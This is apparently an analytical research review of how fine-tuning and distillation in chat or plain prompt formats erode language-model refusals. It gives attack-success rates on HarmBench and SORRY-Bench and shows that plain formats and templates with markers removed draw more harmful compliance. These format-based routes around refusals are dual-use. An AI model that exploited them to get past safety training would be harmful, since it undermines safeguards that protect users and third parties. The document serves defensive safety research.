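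LLaMA's 29.81% ASR with plain formats on both sides also looks wrong, and the true figure may well be closer to 12%. The reported figure is far above those for the two mixed pairings, and plain-format distillation gave about 12.5% with the two alternative measures of the difference between teacher and student. Deleting the boundary tokens from the test prompts lowered the same student's ASR to 17.50%, although it raised the undistilled model's ASR.

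### Mixing the two formats

Budathoki and colleagues ran the experiment closest to format augmentation. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Gemma on a fixed set of Dolly examples, varied the share written in the chat format, and again tested in the canonical template.

| Student | Chat share | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0% | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| LLaMA | 50% | 28.18% | 23.06% | 28.62 |
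| LLaMA | 80% | 29.85% | 24.50% | 28.74 |
| LLaMA | 100% | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Gemma | 0% | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
| Gemma | 50% | 38.94% | 16.88% | 29.60 |
| Gemma | 80% | 44.39% | 18.50% | 30.24 |
| Gemma | 100% | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |

Raising the share of chat-format examples from zero to half increased LLaMA's utility by 3.87 points, and raising it from zero to 100% increased it by 4.28. For Gemma, the increases were 5.97 and 6.55 points. The half-and-half mixture therefore gave about nine-tenths of the full gain for both models. The damage to refusal grew more slowly. On SORRY-Bench, the same mixture caused about 60% of the extra damage that full chat format did to Gemma, and less than a quarter of the (much smaller) extra damage to LLaMA.

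Mixing formats is a better tradeoff than the researchers suggest. They call the protection limited and write that mixing never brings the ASR below that of pure plain format. But in their own table, LLaMA's ASR on HarmBench was 23.06% with half the examples in each format and 29.81% with all of them plain. Their statement would be true if the plain-format figure is an error and the real one is near 12%, which only repeating the run can settle.

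It is also unclear whether mixing protects refusal or only reduces exposure to the chat format. A student trained on a half-and-half mixture sees half as many chat-format examples, and damage grows as training goes on. Training on the chat half alone would show whether the plain half contributes anything.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that a first attempt to teach instruction-tuned models new facts from sentences without a chat template "strongly degraded" their ability to follow instructions. The paper gives no figures, and bare sentences differ from Dolly's questions and answers, but the result is a reason to keep some canonical examples in any mixture.

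### Format gaps before and after distillation

Budathoki and colleagues also tested the students in the plain format. Even before distillation, all three refused less in it than in their own templates. ASR on HarmBench rose from 12.18% in LLaMA's own template to 35.44% in the plain format, from 17.69% to 33.94% for Qwen, and from 11.56% to 17.75% for Gemma. These models are newer than the ones in the 2024 tests, so another generation of safety training had not removed the weakness.

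On SORRY-Bench, the gap grew after distillation in either format:

| Student | Before: canonical / plain | After plain-format distillation | After chat-format distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 26.72% / 35.15% | 27.36% / 50.61% | 30.86% / 54.39% |
| Gemma | 16.04% / 19.92% | 19.18% / 40.99% | 51.36% / 71.51% |
| Qwen | 36.29% / 44.92% | 34.93% / 57.65% | 40.99% / 54.09% |

Plain-format distillation, the safer choice in the canonical template, increased Gemma's gap from about 4 points to 22 and Qwen's from 9 to 23. Testing only in the canonical template would have missed nearly all of this damage. Training in one format and using another is a poor way to make refusal independent of format, because it preserves refusal in the format most people use by letting it weaken in the one used for training.

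Damage also spread from the chat format to the plain format. After chat-format distillation, Gemma complied with 71.51% of the SORRY-Bench requests in the plain format, which it had not seen in distillation. The effect can evidently be larger on formats outside the training data than on those inside it.

Results were less consistent when markers were deleted from HarmBench prompts. Before distillation, LLaMA's ASR rose to 16.38% without the boundary tokens, 22.31% without the role markers, and 35.69% without the whole template. Gemma was less sensitive, with 15.69%, 17.81% and 14.50%, and Qwen was least safe without the role markers. Without the boundary tokens, the chat-format students were still 6 to 9 points less safe than the original models, so those tokens don't account for the safety lost in distillation. On unmarked prompts, the difference was at most about 4 points. Some of the original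 models were already so unsafe on these prompts that distillation had less refusal to remove.

### Consequences for format augmentation

The mixing experiment shows how training on harmless examples in two formats affects existing refusals and a rough measure of usefulness. It doesn't test format augmentation, because none of the distillation data pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Including refusals in both formats might have prevented or even reversed the damage.

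The results are relevant to the harmless examples in paired training such as Shayegani and colleagues'. These examples limit over-refusal, but they can also weaken refusal of harmful requests, especially if their answers differ from those the model would give. A developer who adds harmless examples in a new format without matching refusals could make the model less safe in that format than it was before.

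How well augmented refusals survive later training is a separate question, and strong refusal at the start doesn't guarantee that they will. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two aligned Llama 3 models gave no harmful responses to the test requests, but after fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples, their attack success rates were 85.7% and 59.6%. Their scores on two acquired skills fell much less.

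In 2024, Lyu and colleagues suggested varying the templates during the original safety training, to make models more robust to some template changes and more sensitive to safety prompts. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same refusals, using a single template for one copy and many for the other. Researchers would then fine-tune each copy on identical benign data, in separate runs with the canonical template and a plain format, and measure refusal in both of those formats and in a third that was absent from all the training. Varying the templates would have a lasting benefit if the copy trained on many templates kept more of its refusals in all three formats. If it lost them as fast as the other copy, every later fine-tuning run would need its own refusal data.
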